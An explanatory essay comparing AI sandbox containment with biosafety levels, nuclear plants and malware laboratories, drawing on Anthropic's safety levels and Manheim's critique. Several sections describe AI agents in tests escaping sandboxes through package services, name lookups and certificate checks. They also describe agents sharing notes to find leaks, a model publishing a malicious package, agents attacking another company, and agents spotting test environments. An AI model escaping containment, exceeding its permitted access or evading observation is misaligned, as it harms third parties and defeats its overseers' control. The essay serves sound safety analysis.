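The engineers' case is strong for a sealed test, because evaluators can load the files beforehand and remove the shared services. But a personal agent has to read messages from strangers to be useful, so every sandbox layer must let those messages through. The operator can have another model scan the messages first, but if the two models are similar, text that hijacks the agent may also get past the scanner.

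## Comparing AI containment with biosafety laboratories

Some AI companies have borrowed ideas from biosafety laboratories, where biologists have contained dangerous microbes for decades. Anthropic, for example, named its AI Safety Levels after the biosafety levels that these laboratories use. Whether the comparison is useful depends on how the laboratories work and whether an AI model resembles a microbe in the ways that make their methods effective.

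### What a biosafety level is

A biosafety level is a set of practices, safety equipment and building features for work with microbes. There are four, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, and each includes the precautions of the levels below it. The American definitions are in a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first published in 1984. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is advisory, not a regulation. Its core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means staff have to judge the particular work they plan, because no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions.

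A biosafety risk assessment has six steps, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) from ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety. Staff identify the dangers of the organism, then those of the procedure. They choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions, and ask specialists to review the plan. They then check people's skills and the equipment, and repeat the assessment as the work goes on.

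A biosafety level therefore describes a way of working. Biologists rank organisms on a separate scale of risk groups, from 1 to 4. The two numbers often match, but the procedure can change the biosafety level. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* proposes a table that assigns levels by risk group and procedure. Work with a harmless organism from risk group 1 would normally need only BSL-1, but any step that releases many fine droplets into the air would need BSL-2 practices. For some low-risk procedures with a risk group 3 organism, a laboratory could use an enhanced form of BSL-2 instead of BSL-3 if it met four conditions. Organisms in risk group 4 would need BSL-4 for every procedure.

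In an introduction to biorisk management, Salerno and Gaudioso criticise their field for relying on fixed biosafety levels, as if all work with the same organism carried the same risk. Under that approach, a diagnostic laboratory for avian influenza should look much the same in Minneapolis and Jakarta, no matter who works there or what they do.

### BSL-2 and BSL-4

BSL-2 is for microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk. *Preclinical coronavirus studies and pathology* gives seasonal influenza and the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* as examples. BSL-4 is for microbes such as the Ebola virus, which are often fatal and may have no vaccine or treatment.

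| | BSL-2 | BSL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Limited access, self-closing doors | Change of clothes, then airlocks with airtight doors |
| Handling the microbe | In a safety cabinet if the step may cause splashes or airborne droplets | In a sealed cabinet, or in a full-body suit with its own air supply |
| The room | An ordinary laboratory with surfaces that are easy to clean | A sealed inner shell with its own ventilation, which never recirculates air |
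| Waste | Decontaminated before disposal | Decontaminated before it leaves the laboratory |
| Getting out | Wash hands | Shower |
| Inspection | Routine upkeep | Daily checks of containment and life support |

A safety cabinet is a ventilated workspace that keeps contaminated air away from the person using it. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* describes two kinds of BSL-4 laboratory. In one, staff handle everything in a fully enclosed cabinet. In the other, they wear protective suits. The air pressure is higher inside the suit than outside, so if the suit tears, air flows out and microbes are less likely to get in.

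### What Anthropic borrowed

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet help people much more than a search engine would. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 because it thought such models were too far from the ones it had.

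The company borrowed the word "containment" from biosafety, along with the idea that greater danger should be met with stronger protections, which should be ready before the work starts. Its policy distinguished the risks of merely having a model, such as theft or the model's escape during internal use, from the risks of deploying it. Biosafety has no close counterpart to deployment, because laboratories don't offer dangerous pathogens to the public.

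Anthropic's first policy left out much of what makes a biosafety level specific. It assigned levels according to a model's abilities, much as risk groups rank organisms, and did not set a level for each planned use. It had nothing like BSL-4's detailed building requirements. Anthropic also decided for itself which level a model needed, whereas American laboratories that work with modified genes usually need approval from a biosafety committee, which must include people from outside the institution.

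Anthropic's 2024 revision brought the scheme closer to biosafety by using the levels for sets of safeguards and separately describing the dangerous abilities that trigger them. The 2026 rewrite loosened the connection between the two by dropping the promise to pause and moving the notes on ASLs to an appendix.

The biosafety manual is advisory too, but other rules reinforce it. NIH expects laboratories it funds to follow the manual, and US law separately regulates the most dangerous pathogens. Anthropic faces less outside pressure to follow its policy. However, the regular risk reports Anthropic now writes could be closer to the manual's core principle than the old levels were, if they examine how the company actually uses each model.

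### Knowing the hazard beforehand

Five features of pathogens make laboratory containment practical. People usually know what a pathogen can do before they work with it, and it does not plan. It can leave only by a few physical routes, scientists can study it without releasing it, and staff have some chance of detecting a release.

A virologist who orders a strain of seasonal influenza can look up how it spreads, how ill it makes people and how to kill it. If the data are missing, staff assume the risk is high. According to Boston University, an organism closely related to one that needs BSL-4 has to stay at BSL-4 until there is enough evidence to move it to another level. Anthropic followed a similar rule when it gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

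A developer, by contrast, learns what a new model can do mainly by testing it, so the test environment has to contain abilities that nobody has measured yet. Test results also depend on the test conditions, as OpenAI found when it reran its models with the system prompt and harness of its coding product. A larger budget, a new tool or a missing classifier can change how dangerous a model is even if its weights stay the same. This favors the manual's method, in which staff assess the model and the planned work together, over giving each model a fixed level.

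### A hazard that looks for gaps

Biosafety deals with accidents. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* contrasts it with biosecurity, which deals with theft, misuse and deliberate release. In both cases, any planning is done by people, not by the pathogen.

A small gap that a laboratory could reasonably tolerate may be unacceptable around a model, because a model can search for it. Suppose an enclosure has 1,000 joints and one of them leaks. A droplet that lands on a joint at random has a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting the leak. An agent that tests the joints one after another will find the leak after about 500 attempts on average, and after 1,000 at most. If agents share notes, as OpenAI's did, they can also divide the joints among themselves.

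Over many generations, bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug without any intent. Training can have a similar effect when it rewards a model for getting around restrictions, as happened at OpenAI. But an AI agent can also reason about a barrier it has never encountered, which no microbe can do.

Biosecurity's precautions against insiders fit this danger better than biosafety's precautions against accidental exposure. Laboratories limit access, keep inventories and require a second person's approval because someone inside may be looking for an opportunity to do harm. But a laboratory can also interview a technician, check their past and dismiss them. These measures are harder to apply to an AI model, which can exist in many copies.

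### Routes out and copies

A pathogen can leave a laboratory in the air, in waste, on an object, or on or inside a person. A BSL-4 laboratory has a precaution for each route. Ventilation filters clean the air, an autoclave (a steriliser that uses pressurised steam) treats the waste, and suits and showers protect people and what they carry out. Because the building is hard to change, the routes stay much the same from year to year.

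A model's routes out of a sandbox are mostly digital, and operators keep adding tools that may open new ones. In 2026, agents or researchers got data out of sandboxes through package services, name lookups and certificate checks. An operator can list the connections and trace where they lead, as a biosafety specialist can list the openings in a room, but the operator must do so again after every software change.

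Copying further weakens the comparison. A laboratory can count its vials of a virus and destroy them. Microbes multiply only in a host or suitable growing conditions. An AI company copies a model deliberately, thousands of times if customers need it, and every copy has the same abilities. If a thief takes the weights, nobody can recall them or find out how many copies the thief has made, although running a large model requires expensive hardware.

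Unlike a pathogen, which has to leave the laboratory to infect the public, an AI model can do damage elsewhere while its weights stay where they are. An agent on one company's computers can run commands on another's, so an operator could account for every copy of the weights and still fail to contain the model. Controls on the weights are roughly equivalent to locking the freezer where samples are kept, but controls on tools and network traffic have no close equivalent in a laboratory.

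### Useful work behind the barrier

Virologists mostly want information about the virus, not the live virus. They can grow and measure it in containment, then publish the results without letting it out. They can also kill a sample and study it in an ordinary laboratory. This step is important enough that the sixth edition added an appendix on inactivation and how to verify it.

Customers value a hosted model for outputs they can use outside its contained environment, such as programs they can run. A laboratory can use heat or chemicals to make a virus sample harmless while keeping it useful, but no general method does the same for programs. An operator can scan the code or run it in another sandbox, and can check a mathematical proof for some outputs, but a person will eventually rely on what the model produced. Earlier proposals for an "AI box" had the same problem.

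The comparison works much better for tests than for agents in public use. An evaluator who measures a model's hacking ability needs a score and a record of what happened. The agent does not have to reach a real company to produce these, so the evaluator can close the network and take out only the results, much as a virologist takes measurements out of a laboratory. Most of the 2026 incidents began in tests or in training, where the operator could often have used this approach. A public coding agent has to install libraries and edit a live repository, which it could not do on a closed network.

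Biology has this problem to some extent. A published method for making a virus more dangerous could help somebody misuse it, even if the virus never leaves the laboratory. Similarly, a model can give a harmful answer from an isolated machine.

### Noticing a release

A laboratory may learn of a release because somebody becomes ill, which can take days or weeks, and staff sometimes never discover the cause. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* quotes an earlier review that found no direct cause for most infections acquired in laboratories. People had become infected without an obvious accident in laboratories that followed standard precautions.

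AI companies can review past activity more thoroughly than biosafety laboratories, which cannot replay every movement a biologist makes with a pipette. The companies can record every tool request and message and search those records later, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

The records are useful only if somebody reads them in time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed hours rather than weeks, and unlike most infections, a digital intrusion may produce no signs that the victim would notice. A company that relies on detection therefore needs to respond much faster than a laboratory, but it can also have better evidence.

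### Manheim's objection and the replies

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim compares the overall risks from disease and from AI, not just laboratory risks. He argues that the differences are much more compelling than the similarities.

He first compares what each hazard can attack. A pathogen attacks its host's body, which changes slowly, has evolved defences and has been studied extensively. AI could harm computers, infrastructure, the economy, courts and governments as well as bodies, and few of these have defences designed against it. He then compares the means of protection. Public health has large budgets, tested methods and an international ban on biological weapons, while protection against AI was mostly theoretical when he wrote.

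Manheim found no AI equivalent to the laws that specify which diseases doctors must report and to whom, or to laboratory safety rules, which are largely effective when people follow them. He also points out that biologists accept safety rules partly because the rules protect them, since a technician who skips a step may catch the disease. An engineer who opens a firewall to finish an experiment faces no such danger, so an AI developer cannot assume that its staff will be as careful as laboratory workers.

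Part of this comparison is out of date, though Manheim's point about personal danger still holds. He wrote when the effect of the EU's AI Act was still unclear, and the Act now requires companies with the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

Some readers disputed Manheim's account of biology. One said pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim answered that those hosts are also fairly fixed targets. Another doubted that an immunologist would call the field well understood, since most practical questions still need laboratory tests and trials. Manheim agreed that the uncertainty was great but said biologists at least know which tests would settle a question. In his view, AI developers cannot verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even then they learn little about later misuse.

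A reader named Steve objected to the question itself. He argued that any two things are similar in some respects and different in others, so a comparison can be judged only by the point somebody uses it to make. He and Manheim, for example, might have similar anatomy but quite different taste in films, so asking whether they were alike overall would be meaningless. Steve also argued that nobody can explain AI without comparing it to something familiar.

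Manheim accepted that comparisons are necessary but said that people use this one carelessly. He did not object to saying that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against something that grows exponentially, but he strongly opposed the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. In the title, he called the analogy "often" unhelpful.

By that stage Steve and Manheim disagreed less than the title suggests. Steve is right that a difference between AI containment and biosafety matters only if the argument depends on it. For example, the range of AI's possible targets has little bearing on whether an evaluator should inspect a network before each test. But Manheim's warning applies to numbered safety levels, which can lead people to assume that the precautions are as well tested as those in a BSL-4 laboratory.

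### Human error, training and reports

People who defend the comparison usually want AI companies to copy laboratory practices such as graded precautions, training and incident reports, and aren't claiming that the risks are equal. Graded precautions let a company do routine work cheaply and save the most restrictive conditions for the few experiments that need them.

Laboratory accidents also resemble the incidents of 2026. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, 69.3% of them due to procedural errors by staff. A high biosafety level did not protect people when procedures failed. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. Four of the six documented cases came from the same BSL-3 laboratory in China, and the one in Taiwan came from a BSL-4 laboratory.

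Anthropic's open test networks and OpenAI's decision to let a run continue after an alert were also human errors. They seem to be a reason for more training, though the evidence from laboratories that training helps is mixed. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine infections, most of them in highly educated people with years of experience. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that a laboratory at the University of New Mexico had an anthrax incident in 2003 and another accident the following year.

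A better lesson may be to rely less on people making no mistakes. ABSA International notes that the sixth edition puts more emphasis on the hierarchy of controls, a ranking that safety specialists use in many industries. The best option is to remove the hazard or replace it with something safer. Physical barriers come next, then rules and training, and finally protective clothing. An AI company could apply the same order. Replacing a live package service with a read-only store removes a route to the internet, while a firewall blocks the route but leaves it in place. Telling the agent which systems to avoid is only a rule, and such an instruction was the main limit in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

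Laboratories also inspect their barriers on a schedule. BSL-3 laboratories verify their facilities' performance every year, and BSL-4 laboratories inspect essential systems every day. A short network check before each AI test would be a similar practice and easier to automate.

Incident reporting may be the biosafety practice most worth copying. Canadian law requires laboratories to report incidents to a national system. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) covers 928 reports from 2016 to 2022. Of these, 361 were confirmed exposures and 355 were confirmed cases in which nobody had been exposed. Reports of the second kind are valuable because they show where precautions nearly failed, or failed without harm. A similar system for AI could record both blocked and successful attempts to reach the internet, which outsiders currently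 have no way to count.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists mostly American accidents, probably because the United States does a lot of research on such pathogens and lets investigators request official records. Similarly, an AI company that reports many containment incidents may have worse containment than its rivals, or it may just be looking harder for incidents.

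### "Escape", "quarantine" and "outbreak"

In one test, Anthropic told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation, but a misunderstanding had left the network open to the internet. The model published a malicious software package, and real systems installed it. Writers often describe such events in the language of disease, which fits some parts of this case better than others.

ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* puts "escape" in quotation marks and calls the cause a misconfiguration, which is a more useful description because it identifies what the operator needs to fix. "Escape" suggests that something got through a barrier and is now somewhere else, but in this case there was no barrier, and the model could publish a package without its weights going anywhere. The word also suggests that the model wanted to get out, although it had been told there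 was no outside to reach.

ITPro goes too far, however, when it extends this view to OpenAI. It suggests that the notes an agent left for others may have been an ordinary update to a file it was supposed to maintain. OpenAI's timeline contradicts this. Two agents broke out of their containers, and "escape" is a fair word for that, whatever their motives.

"Quarantine" means keeping people apart after a possible exposure until it is clear that they are not infected. The term fits the package quite well, because a registry can withdraw it and the owners of affected computers can disconnect them until someone has checked them. Antivirus programs already use the word in this sense. Stopping one run of the model, however, does not affect other runs of the same weights, so the term is a bad fit there. The model also has no incubation period after which it becomes safe, and its tendency to attack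 a similar target will persist unless someone changes the model or its environment.

An "outbreak" would require several cases. Epidemiologists distinguish outbreaks that spread from person to person from those with a common source, as when many guests eat the same bad food. Several test runs that all misuse one open network resemble a common-source outbreak, so the remedy is to close the network, and separating the runs from one another would not help. OpenAI's message board was closer to an outbreak that spreads from person to person, and separating the agents would have helped, because agents that read the notes acted on them and added their own.

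### Nuclear plants

Unlike a laboratory, a nuclear plant serves the public continuously, as a hosted model does. Its operators can't finish and clean up as they would after an experiment, so they have to detect faults, make repairs and train new staff while the plant is supplying electricity or ready to do so.

Nuclear engineers also did much of the work on how layers of protection fail together. The simple formula for common-cause failures came from reactor safety studies in the 1970s. Designers put safety systems in separate rooms with separate power supplies so that one fire cannot disable them all. An AI company could do the equivalent by giving each network control its own credentials and administrators.

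The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why the last layer of containment should not depend on the operators. A valve stuck open, and staff who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. OpenAI's staff also made a poor decision after an alert in June 2026, and no outer barrier stopped the agents from later attacking another company.

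The nuclear industry's rules are another strength of the comparison. In the United States, a federal regulator licenses each plant and keeps inspectors on site, and operators must report certain events within hours. AI companies face no rules this strict. But a reactor changes slowly and obeys well-understood physics, whereas a company may replace its model several times a year. A nuclear plant can also keep its fuel behind thick walls while harmless electricity leaves on a wire, but a model's useful and harmful outputs leave through the same connection.

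### Malware laboratories

Security researchers study hostile programs by running them in disposable virtual machines. They usually cut the network or replace it with a simulated one, record what the program does, and then restore the machine to an earlier state. AI companies use many of the same tools for agents, and the tools have the same weaknesses there. A hostile program can escape through digital routes, is easy to copy, and may have been designed to defeat the test environment.

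Some malware checks whether it is being observed. WannaCry, a program that spread around the world in 2017 and locked people's files, tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted the spread by registering the address, thought WannaCry's creators had meant the check to detect analysis laboratories, which often answer every request with a fake reply. The agents in the test of Gemini 4 Argon similarly recognised a local copy of a website and went looking for the real one.

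A malware laboratory is therefore the best of these models for a hacking test, especially for the network and the clean-up afterwards. The evaluator can discard the whole environment after each run, including any shared service that could keep notes or credentials for the next run, as OpenAI's package service kept both.

Malware laboratories are a weaker guide to containing AI agents in everyday use. Most malware follows instructions that its author wrote in advance, so it cannot study an unfamiliar laboratory and invent a new way out. Researchers also don't need the malware to do a job for them. An office worker who gives an agent access to email and a shared folder wants its changes to last after the session, but restoring the machine to its earlier state would erase that work along with any damage.
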